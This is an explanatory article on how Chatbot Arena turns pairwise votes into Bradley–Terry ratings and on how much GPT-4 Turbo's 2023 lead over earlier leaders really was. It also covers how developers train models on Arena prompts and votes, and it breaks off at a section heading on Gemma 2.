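# Chatbot Arena ratings: how they work, how they can be inflated, and why early leads were larger

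## How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from AI models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. The operators use millions of these votes to calculate a numerical rating for each model, then rank the models on a public leaderboard that AI developers cite widely. A high rating shows that voters liked a model's answers. It is harder to tell whether the model is also more capable than its rivals, and doing so requires some knowledge of how the ratings are produced.

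Researchers at UC Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 as part of LMSYS, a research collective. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes. In September 2024 the site moved to its own address and became LMArena, which was meant to give it more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the team announced that it was starting a company, which shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. At that point the company counted more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

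According to the Arena's *FAQ*, the company sells evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs, so it ranks models made by some of its own customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June 2026. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). There are now separate leaderboards for images, video, web programming and other work. The oldest and best known covers written chat, and on 22 November 2026 it listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

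### One battle

A user who wants help with a cover letter, for example, types the request into battle mode, the Arena's setting for anonymous comparison. The Arena sends it to two models from its pool and shows their answers side by side. The user then votes for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". A user who cannot decide after one answer from each model can keep chatting with both until they can choose.

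Voters choose their own prompts and judge the answers without a rubric. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), explained that a consistent rubric is hard to impose on so many different people. Choosing between two answers is much easier for a voter than scoring each one.

The Arena shows the names of the two models as soon as the user votes. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ratings. After each vote the Arena draws a new pair, even within the same chat. Users can also choose the two models themselves in a side-by-side mode, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard, because a user who knows the names may be voting for a brand.

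The Arena also throws out some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It caps the number of votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025, it has removed users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

### What a gap in points means

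The rating scale comes from chess, where the Elo system has ranked players for over sixty years. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If one model stands d points above another, the probability that it wins a battle between them is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d = 0, P is one half. When d = 400, the power of ten is 1/10, so P = 1/1.1, or about 91%. Smaller gaps give the following values of P.

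| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 64 | 59% |
| 400 | 91% |

Every 400 points of lead multiplies the higher-rated model's odds of winning by ten, and every 40 points multiplies them by about 1.26. The lower-rated model therefore still wins often, even when the lead looks large on the leaderboard. A model that trails by 64 points wins about four battles in ten.

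The 7-point row shows the gap at the top of the text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. A user comparing the two would prefer Carbon's answer about 51 times in 100. If the two models were compared only with each other, it would take between 9,000 and 10,000 decisive battles to distinguish a true 51% from an even split with 95% confidence. For a 64-point gap, it would take a little over 100.

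### From Elo to the Bradley–Terry model

In its first months, the Arena calculated ratings the way chess federations do, updating them after every battle with the formula new rating = old rating + K × (S − E). Here S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the win probability from the formula above, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one.

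This rule is flawed for ranking AI models because the order of the battles affects the ratings. Suppose two models both start at 1,000, with K set to 32, and battle each other twice. The first model wins the first battle, which takes it to 1,016 and its opponent to 984. Because it is now the favourite, it loses 17.5 points when it loses the second battle, more than the 16 it gained from the win. It finishes about 3 points behind its opponent, although each has one win and one loss. Giving later results more weight is useful in chess, where players improve and decline and recent games say more about their present strength, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change.

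LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 gave this as a main reason for abandoning online Elo. Another reason was that the Arena has the complete history of all battles, so it doesn't need a method designed to work one game at a time. The online ratings had also been unstable. LMSYS had steadied them by shuffling the battles into 1,000 different orders and combining the results, but this produced margins of error that were too wide. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, explains that an online score never converges, whereas a score calculated from all the data does, provided there is a fixed strength for it to converge to.

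The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It keeps the win formula and drops the updating. Each model m has one fixed but unknown strength, which Chiang and colleagues write as ξ, and the probability that m beats a rival m′ is

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

This is the Elo formula with a different base for the power. To find the strengths, the Arena uses maximum likelihood. Any proposed set of strengths implies a probability for every result on record, and the method searches for the set under which the actual results were most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all battles, of

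h × log p + (1 − h) × log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the first model wins and h is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 90% costs little when the favourite wins and a great deal when it loses. If every battle has the same weight, the best solution has a simple property: each model's predicted number of wins, added up over all its battles, equals the number it really won.

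The last step is to multiply the strengths by 400 and add 1,000, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call "purely cosmetic". It puts the numbers in the range familiar from chess without changing the predictions.

The formula handles only wins and losses, so ties have to be converted. In December 2023 LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the percentages in the table above include half of the ties. This choice also affects the size of rating gaps. A model that wins 45 battles, loses 25 and ties 30 scores 60%, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points. If ties were left out, it would score 64%, and the gap would be about 102 points.

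A tie is probably not good evidence that two models are equally strong. If both correctly name the capital of France, for example, the user learns nothing about which is better. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of battles ended in a draw. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3% in relative terms. They tested rating systems that update after every battle, so the gain may not carry over in full to the Arena's calculation.

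### Three models and a refit

The Arena recalculates every rating from all the votes, so a model's rating can change long after people have stopped voting on it. An invented example with three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, shows how.

Suppose Ash wins 64 of 100 battles against Birch, and Birch wins 64 of 100 against Cedar, but Ash and Cedar never meet. A win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of 100 points, so the fit puts Ash 100 above Birch and Birch 100 above Cedar. If the average is set at 1,000, the ratings are 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Setting the average at 1,200 instead would add 200 to every rating and change no prediction. Because Ash and Cedar have both played Birch, the fit can also compare them with each other. It places Ash 200 points above Cedar, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 76%.

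Ash and Cedar then meet for 100 battles, and Ash wins 64 instead of the expected 76. No three ratings can match all these results exactly, because if Ash is 100 points above Birch and Birch is 100 above Cedar, Ash must be 200 above Cedar rather than the 100 that 64 wins implies. The best fit puts Ash 67 points above Birch and Birch 67 above Cedar.

| Votes in the calculation | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
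|---|---|---|---|
| Ash–Birch and Birch–Cedar, 100 each | 1,100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| The same, plus 100 of Ash–Cedar | 1,067 | 1,000 | 933 |
| The same, plus 1,000 of Ash–Cedar, all votes equal | 1,052 | 1,000 | 948 |

Refitting the ratings has shrunk Ash's lead over Birch by a third, with no new battles between them. The real leaderboard is also refit whenever new votes or new models come in, so the gap between two models today can differ from the gap in an old screenshot even if neither model has changed.

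In the last row of the table, the Arena pairs Ash with Cedar more often. The win rate for that pair is still 64%, but with ten times as many votes it has more influence on the compromise, and Ash's lead drops to 52 points. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair, so that a rare pairing counts as much as a common one. With those weights, the figures in the last row return to those in the second. If the results fitted a single scale perfectly, the weights would change the ratings only by chance.

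An early case on the real leaderboard involved GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. LMSYS had pooled the votes for its March and June versions under one name. It separated them in December because the new method assumes that a model stays the same. The March version was then rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS was not sure why. Voters might really have preferred the older version, or the users might have changed over the summer. The March version had also left the Arena before many of the newer models arrived, so its rating against them depended entirely on intermediaries, as Ash's did against Cedar. LMSYS put the March version back online, and after about 1,000 new votes its results were holding up.

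The level of the numbers is arbitrary, as the example suggests. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's description of the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes a sample calculation on a public set of votes, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. The top model on the text leaderboard in November 2026 had 1,527. The 403-point difference is meaningless because the two scores come from separate fits.

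### How certain a rating is

A rating is an estimate from a sample of votes, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. The Arena reports this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025 it calculated the interval by bootstrapping. It drew a new data set of the same size at random from the recorded battles, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings, then repeated this many times to see how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

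In the sample calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval runs from 1,118 to 1,131. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is third with 1,093, but its interval is more than twice as wide, from 1,078 to 1,108. LMArena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the sample, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole interval lies above Grok 4's, and seven models have intervals that reach above the bottom of Grok 4's, so Grok 4 could be anywhere from second to eighth.

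For a long time the leaderboard showed only each model's best possible rank. This favored new models, because a model with few votes has a wide confidence interval, which raises its best possible rank. The Arena now sorts models by rating and shows the spread beside it.

These intervals measure the luck of the draw and nothing else. If the voters share a taste for long answers, a million more votes will make the interval narrower around a number that contains that taste. (The Arena has an adjustment for length and formatting, which it calls style control.)

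### Which models meet

The Arena's rule for pairing models is not purely random and has changed several times. At launch, LMSYS paired models based on how it already ranked them, then switched to uniform sampling to get better coverage. Chiang and colleagues later proposed choosing the pair for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In simulations, this method needed 4,400 battles to estimate every pair's win rate to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The reduction was slight for the ratings themselves, from 17,200 battles to 16,400.

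LMArena (2025) acknowledged that it shows the best and newest models more often, both because people come to the site partly to try them for free and because it wants to settle the ratings of new models quickly. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in May of that year, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, a model in the top ten had a weight of 3, and most others had a weight of 1.

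The current rules, in the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), are looser. Public models typically have equal chances of being picked, but new and leading ones get more battles. Developers may also test unreleased models under code names, so every battle includes at least one public model, and at least a fifth of battles are between public models only. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The Arena may retire models that are out of date or no longer available, but their old battles stay in the calculation, so LLaMA 13B, which was on the first leaderboard in 2023, still ranked 426th in November 2026.

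The Arena maintains that its reweighting keeps ratings unbiased however it sets these chances. Reweighting corrects the proportions, as in the example of Ash and Cedar, but it cannot make up for missing votes, and the Arena noted in July 2025 that an improved weighting scheme had made the intervals wider. That same month, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reported a test of several rating systems against votes held back from the calculation. Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when the models had even numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that is common in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. There is a separate dispute over how unevenly the Arena has treated different companies' models.

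### Who votes, and on what

The Arena samples which models to compare, but the voters are volunteers who write their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The prompts came through a free chat page, so they may not resemble those a hospital or a software company would use. They were still varied, as an automatic sorting found 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total.

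A model's rating depends a good deal on which prompts people bring. The same paper compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. The programming result would correspond to a rating gap of nearly 600 points, and the film result to about 23. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be chance. If the public had asked the Arena more about films and less about code, the two models' ratings would have been closer.

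Ratings also depend on how well voters judge the answers. Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models and had Berkeley graduate students judge the answers again, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the public in 73–83% of cases and with each other in 79–90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference to ordinary users making mistakes or missing factual errors.

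That is decent agreement, but the experts saw a larger gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B. Judging the same answers, the public preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. Those rates correspond to a gap of about 250 rating points for the public and roughly 370 and 330 for the experts. Because the experts read more carefully, this suggests that Arena ratings can understate a gap in accuracy when the errors are hard to spot.

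### Votes from direct chat

Until 2026, every vote on the text leaderboard came from someone who had chosen to judge a battle. Most chatbot users instead pick a model and talk to it, which the Arena calls direct chat. In March 2026, the Arena began converting 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. It started counting votes from these battles on 12 May and said it would add the votes collected since March over the following month.

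The new votes come from conversations already under way, where prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. This probably brings the ratings closer to real use, but the change in prompts could also cause part of any movement in the ratings during 2026. The Arena leaves out sessions in which the user skips the vote, so each new vote is a clear choice of one answer. Since ties pull ratings together, a growing share of votes without ties could also spread the models' ratings slightly further apart.

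The Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the model they had been talking to earlier in the conversation. The Arena corrected both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, the calculation now reads:

log-odds that the left answer wins = strength of left model − strength of right model + left-side bonus + same-company bonus

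The fit estimates the two bonuses and the models' strengths together from the votes, but the ratings use only the strengths. If a model tends to win only when an earlier answer came from its own company, the fit attributes that advantage to the same-company term instead of the model's strength.

The preference for the left is less worrying than the company bias, because it helps every model equally as long as each appears on the left about half the time. The company bias would not even out. A company whose models are popular in direct chat would have more conversations in which its other models had the advantage, and this would raise their ratings. The correction should remove the average effect, but it would miss differences between companies, for instance if users of one company's models were unusually attached to their style.

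### What a rating takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each language model stays the same while people vote on it. This is easy to guarantee for a model with published weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, but a model that runs on its developer's servers can change without notice. OpenAI's service automatically switched from the March to the June version of GPT-4 on 27 June 2023, and for months the Arena's single GPT-4 rating mixed the two versions. LMSYS said that it tries to use a fixed version where the developer allows it.

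The method also assumes that one number can describe how good a model is. But the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 depended on the topic, and a single rating averages over whatever the public happened to ask. Chiang and colleagues knew that the assumption is only roughly true, and they calculate their intervals with a technique that remains valid when it fails. The intervals are then for the best single-number summary of the votes, so a model can have a precise rating and still be the wrong choice for a particular job. Separate leaderboards for coding, particular occupations and expert prompts show some of the differences that the overall rating hides. Expert prompts made up 5.5% of all prompts when the Arena introduced that category in November 2025.

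Finally, the calculation treats every vote that passes the filters as an honest opinion about two answers. Model names are hidden to stop people voting for a favourite, but a voter who recognises a model by its style can still do so, and that vote counts the same as any other. Careless votes mostly make the differences between models less clear, but votes that consistently favour one model raise its rating, and the confidence interval does not reflect this bias.

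## GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023: was it the largest jump?

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the model went straight to the top of the Arena, more than 40 points ahead of its rivals. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote the same day that new leaders are usually barely ahead. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert called this the second biggest jump in the Arena's history, behind only "GPT-4 Turbo overtaking Claude 1". OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, and Claude 1 was Anthropic's first model. Lambert thought the earlier jump was so large because models then "were not really trained for the benchmark", so progress was much faster.

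That explanation is worth testing only if the jump happened roughly as described. GPT-4 Turbo did enter the Arena with an unusually large lead. But the model it overtook was GPT-4, not Claude 1, and the size of the lead depends heavily on the version of GPT-4 and the leaderboard used.

### Who was first before GPT-4 Turbo

Each refit changes old ratings, so checking whether GPT-4 Turbo's jump was the largest requires the leaderboards as originally published. The Arena has released a dataset of every leaderboard it has published since May 2023. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, also hosts copies of the original files from 2023.

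GPT-4, Claude 1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, joined the Arena in its second week. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) ranked 13 models from 13,000 votes, with these three at the top.

| Model | Rating on 8 May 2023 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,274 |
| Claude 1 (listed as Claude-v1) | 1,224 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,155 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1,083 |

Only 66 battles between GPT-4 and Claude 1 had not ended in a tie, and Claude won 32 of them. That nearly even split corresponds to a gap of about 10 points, so most of GPT-4's 50-point lead came from doing better against other models. The two figures don't really conflict, though. With a true lead of 50 points, GPT-4 would be expected to win about 38 of the 66 battles, and chance could easily explain why it won 34.

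GPT-4's lead was still 49 points on 19 June, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). It began to shrink after the June version of GPT-4 replaced the March one under the same entry. The lead was 42 points in Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230717* (2023) and 32 in Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20230905* (2023). By 8 November it was 16 points, with GPT-4 at 1,169 and Claude 1 second at 1,153, according to Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231108* (2023), the last file without GPT-4 Turbo.

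GPT-4 Turbo first appears eight days later, in Hugging Face's *leaderboard table 20231116* (2023), with 1,210 points. That was 51 points above GPT-4, at 1,159, and 64 above Claude 1, now third at 1,146. There is no sign that Claude 1 was briefly first in between. The file list in Hugging Face's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard*, a duplicate of the Arena's own leaderboard page, has nothing between those two dates.

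GPT-4's rating fell by 10 points between the earlier file and the later one, and Claude 1's fell by 7, so ratings from the two files shouldn't be compared directly. Subtracting GPT-4's 1,169 in the earlier file from GPT-4 Turbo's 1,210 in the later one gives a gap of 41 points, which is 10 points too small.

### Where "Claude 1" may have come from

Lambert's post gives no chart or table for the comparison, so any explanation of the wording is a guess. Lambert may have been comparing companies rather than models. After GPT-4 Turbo arrived, CIO Dive reported that OpenAI models held the top three places, followed by Claude 1 and then Claude 2, which made Claude 1 the highest-ranked model from any other company.

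Some charts of Arena history show only one line per company. A later example, mayerwin's *Arena AI Model ELO History*, plots each company's highest-rated flagship model. On such a chart, OpenAI's line would switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo once Turbo's rating was higher, and the nearest other line would be Anthropic's, 64 points lower at Claude 1's rating. This accounts for the mention of Claude but not for "overtaking", since OpenAI's line had been above Anthropic's since May.

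Lambert could also have mixed up two events. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 Turbo in March 2024, as Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported, and OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo the next month. That version did rank above Claude 3 Opus, but its lead was only 9 points, far from a record, in a copy of the 2 April 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face.

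Correcting the error reduces the jump from 64 points to 51 on the leaderboard of the time. That is still more than the "40+" Lambert gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by at most 11 points.

### One GPT-4 or two

Three weeks later, the same jump looked either larger or much smaller, depending on which version of GPT-4 it was measured from. In LMSYS's update of 7 December 2023, Chiang and colleagues listed the March version (GPT-4-0314) and the June version (GPT-4-0613) separately. Their table had GPT-4 Turbo first with 1,217 points, GPT-4-0613 second with 1,153 and Claude 2.1 third with 1,118, so GPT-4 Turbo appeared to lead by 64 points.

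However, the table left out GPT-4-0314, whose rating of 1,201 appeared only in the text. That was only 16 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo would be expected to win about 52% of battles between the two.

Pooling the versions affects Lambert's ranking. If LMSYS had kept them apart from the start, GPT-4-0314 would probably have been in first place before GPT-4 Turbo, and the jump in December would have been 16 points, much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The pooled entry hid this because by November its rating was much closer to the June version's than to GPT-4-0314's.

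Chiang and colleagues thought the 49-point gap between the two GPT-4 versions could have come from a change in the voters, from the March version's lack of battles against newer models, or from a real preference for the March version. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a useful comparison, because OpenAI had replaced its older version in much the same way. Its June version was slightly ahead of the older one, with 1,112 points to 1,106. If a change in voters or a lack of newer opponents generally raised the ratings of older versions, it should have raised the old GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating too. This favours a real preference for the March GPT-4, although the distortion could have been worse for a model at the very top, which had few close rivals against which to measure it.

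After LMSYS brought GPT-4-0314 back, its win rates held up over its first 1,000 votes, some of which came from battles with GPT-4-0613, but over a longer period it lost much of its advantage. In the March 2024 leaderboard that Tom's Guide reproduced, GPT-4-0314 had 33,499 votes and was 27 points above GPT-4-0613. By April 2025 it had 55,973 votes and the gap was 23 points, with a margin of error of 3 points on each rating.

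Roughly half of the original gap disappeared once the two versions faced the same opponents and voters. The remaining 23 points are too large a gap to be chance, and probably reflect a real preference for the March version. The effects of changed voters and missing opponents on the original gap can't be separated, because bringing GPT-4-0314 back addressed both problems at once. The old votes still count towards the ratings, so the remaining gap may include a little of either effect.

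### Votes, method and refits

GPT-4 Turbo's rating in December 2023 was based on 7,007 votes. In the April 2025 leaderboard, models with about that many votes had margins of error of 5 to 7 points. Including the uncertainty in GPT-4-0613's rating, the sampling error in the 64-point gap was probably no more than about 9 points. The 51-point gap on 16 November was less certain because GPT-4 Turbo had been on the Arena for at most about a week.

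The 16-point gap over GPT-4-0314 was much weaker evidence than either. GPT-4-0314 had left the Arena more than four months before GPT-4 Turbo arrived, so there were no battles between the two until it returned. The Arena had a little over 20 models at the time, so if LMSYS had spread the 1,000 new votes evenly among them, about 50 would have come from battles with GPT-4 Turbo. Fifty battles are too few to distinguish an even match from a 90-point lead. The 16-point gap therefore depended almost entirely on how each model had done against other models, at different times and with different voters.

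In the December update, LMSYS also replaced online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model. The new method probably doesn't explain why the jump grew from 51 points to 64, because the method and three weeks of extra votes together changed GPT-4 Turbo's leads over three other models on both leaderboards by no more than 4 points. Its lead over Vicuna-33B, an open model, went from 120 points to 124, its lead over Llama 2 70B went from 145 to 148, and its lead over OpenChat-3.5 stayed at 140. Chiang and colleagues likewise found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings.

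Most of the growth in GPT-4 Turbo's lead must then have come from splitting GPT-4. Removing the March votes left a weaker GPT-4 entry, which made the lead over it larger. The method still mattered indirectly, because it was the reason LMSYS split the versions.

Later refits moved the jump much further.

| Leaderboard | GPT-4 Turbo | Lead over GPT-4-0314 | Lead over GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | 1,210 | 51 (versions pooled) | 51 (versions pooled) |
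| 7 December 2023 | 1,217 | 16 | 64 |
| March 2024 | 1,251 | 66 | 93 |
| 2 April 2025 | 1,250 | 64 | 87 |
| 5 December 2025 | 1,313 | 27 | 38 |

Between December 2023 and March 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4-0314 grew from 16 points to 66. About a third of the increase came from the fall in GPT-4-0314's rating after its return. The rest came from GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 34 points as its vote count rose from 7,007 to 54,141. That gain is several times the margin of error, so chance in the early votes cannot fully explain it. The voters, their prompts or the mix of opponents had probably changed as well. The jump grew as more votes came in, so the small number of early votes had not inflated it.

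By the time Lambert wrote, GPT-4 Turbo's rating was about 64 points above that of the stronger GPT-4. Its leads over Claude 1 in November 2023 and over GPT-4-0613 that December were the same size, so it is easy to attribute the figure to the wrong pair of models.

The last row of the table is less certain because it comes from a mirror of the Arena leaderboard that has lost the model names, leaving only developers and vote counts to identify the models. Both match closely. For example, an OpenAI model with 101,117 votes is almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, which had 103,760 in April. If the matches are right, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4-0314 fell by more than half in eight months, even though hardly anyone can still have been voting on either model.

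Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, is a likely reason for the drop. In April 2025, GPT-4 Turbo was just above Claude 3 Opus in the ordinary ranking and just below it in the style-controlled one. In the December ratings it is 9 points below Claude 3 Opus, as we would expect if those ratings include style control. If they do, part of what voters liked about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 was the length and layout of its answers. The Arena had also changed how it weights battles by then, so style may not account for the whole drop.

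The three models are in the same order in the Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026, with GPT-4 Turbo 284th, GPT-4-0314 307th and GPT-4-0613 318th. Claude 1 is no longer listed, so the comparison Lambert described can't be made from the current leaderboard.

### A larger jump, and what GPT-4 Turbo's measured

Taken literally, the largest jump was the original GPT-4's, when it joined the Arena in May 2023. Until then the Arena had only nine open models. In the table of 8 May, GPT-4 was 191 points above the best of them, Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had made by training Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. That lead was enough to win about 75% of battles. We can learn very little from this about the pace of progress, because GPT-4 had already been out for almost two months when the Arena added it. It is reasonable to leave GPT-4 out, but then "the biggest jump in history" means the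 biggest after the Arena's first two weeks.

With that exception, GPT-4 Turbo's jump was large by later standards too. In the April 2025 ratings, GPT-4 Turbo is 64 points above GPT-4-0314, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, is 29 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

A large jump in Arena rating need not mean an equally large jump in ability, and the 2023 leaderboard files give some reason to doubt that it did here. They also list scores on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups on which GPT-4 grades each model out of ten. In the Hugging Face file of 16 November 2023, Claude 1 scores 7.90, GPT-4 8.99 and GPT-4 Turbo 9.32. The gain from Claude 1 to GPT-4 was therefore more than a point, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo was about a third of a point. In the Arena ratings the second gain was larger, at 51 points compared with 13 for the first.

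The contrast is smaller when the two versions of GPT-4 are counted separately, but it remains. In March 2024, GPT-4-0314 was 39 points above Claude 1 and 66 below GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench is an imperfect check, because a score close to ten leaves little room for improvement and a GPT-4 grader may favour answers like its own. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Claude 1 scored 77.0%. The file had no MMLU score for GPT-4 Turbo, so we can't use the exam to measure how much better it was.

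Some people who used GPT-4 Turbo every day thought it was worse than GPT-4. One of them, endolith, complained in *How does GPT-4 Turbo do so well?*, a discussion on the leaderboard's Hugging Face page, that it was vaguer, "lazy" and no longer followed standing instructions. Others in the discussion suspected that the Arena rarely tests the tasks GPT-4 Turbo struggled with. Trying a hard task there is unappealing when both models may be weak, and long chats become awkward once the two answers diverge. One participant plotted the data and confirmed that the vast majority of Arena conversations had a single turn. Not everyone thought GPT-4 Turbo was worse, and much of the criticism was about ChatGPT, where the app itself could have caused some of the problems.

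## Training on Arena prompts and votes: Gemma 2 and a controlled experiment

Lambert thought GPT-4 Turbo's jump was so large because developers had not yet begun training their models for the Arena. Training for the Arena is harder than training for an exam such as MMLU, because visitors write new prompts every day and there is no answer key to memorise. But developers can still learn what visitors usually ask and which answers they usually like. Google trained its Gemma 2 models on prompts collected by the Arena's operators. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities ran an experiment to see how much Arena data can help.

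### From votes to training

A chatbot starts as a base model, trained on a huge collection of documents to predict text but with little training in answering requests. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training. Arena data can enter this stage in several ways.

The simplest way to train on Arena data uses only the prompts. The developer has a stronger model answer requests that people typed into the Arena, then trains the new model to reproduce those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The new model therefore learns from the kinds of requests that Arena visitors make.

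A developer who also has the votes can train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. Each vote includes a prompt, two answers and the user's choice. The reward model scores each answer, and developers usually train it with the same Bradley–Terry formula that the leaderboard uses, replacing the strengths of two language models with the scores of two answers.

The reward model learns to score any answer, including answers nobody has voted on. Training adjusts it until the answers that won tend to score higher than the answers that lost. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of voters would choose A.

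The developer can then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The new model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times without new votes, so a limited number of votes can guide training on a very large number of answers. Developers call the combination reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

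Because the reward model and the leaderboard use the same formula, higher reward scores should lead to a higher rating. If the reward model predicted Arena voters perfectly, raising the score of every answer by one unit would raise the rating by up to about 174 points. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a model that trains against it for too long starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

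Developers can also benefit from the data without training on it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer might use the mix of Arena prompts to decide how much of each kind of training data to include. It might also generate artificial prompts that resemble a small sample of real ones. In either case, a search of the training data for Arena conversations could find few or none.

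### Where the data comes from

Much of this data is public. In September 2023, members of the Arena team released *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models collected between April and August that year. Some came from Arena battles and others from people chatting with a single model on the same website. The dataset doesn't include votes, and almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, which was much weaker than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues still thought the prompts were valuable, because a developer could have a better model answer them.

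They also used the data to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Training on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models raised its MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 6.03, close to the 6.17 of Vicuna 7B, which was trained on eleven times as much text. Another version, trained on 39,000 conversations with open models selected by users' votes, scored 5.86. Even the open-model answers that users preferred were worse training examples than the answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The dataset may contain some MT-Bench questions, so these scores could be a little too high.

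The Arena has since released votes as well. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* came with 140,000 conversations, each including both answers and the vote, which is what a developer needs to train a reward model. Companies also collect data privately, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to it. Under the policy Singh and colleagues described, developers could also request 20% of the battles involving their models, including the votes. Cohere obtained 43,729 battles this way, though companies with more models on the Arena could collect far more.

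The dates give some support to Lambert's account of 2023. The million conversations were released about two months before GPT-4 Turbo, and only 7,304 of them were with GPT-4 and 7,578 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had probably received little Arena data by then. But it had feedback from ChatGPT's own users, whose tastes must have overlapped with those of Arena voters, so GPT-4 Turbo could have learned to please Arena voters without OpenAI aiming at the Arena.

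### What Google reported about Gemma 2

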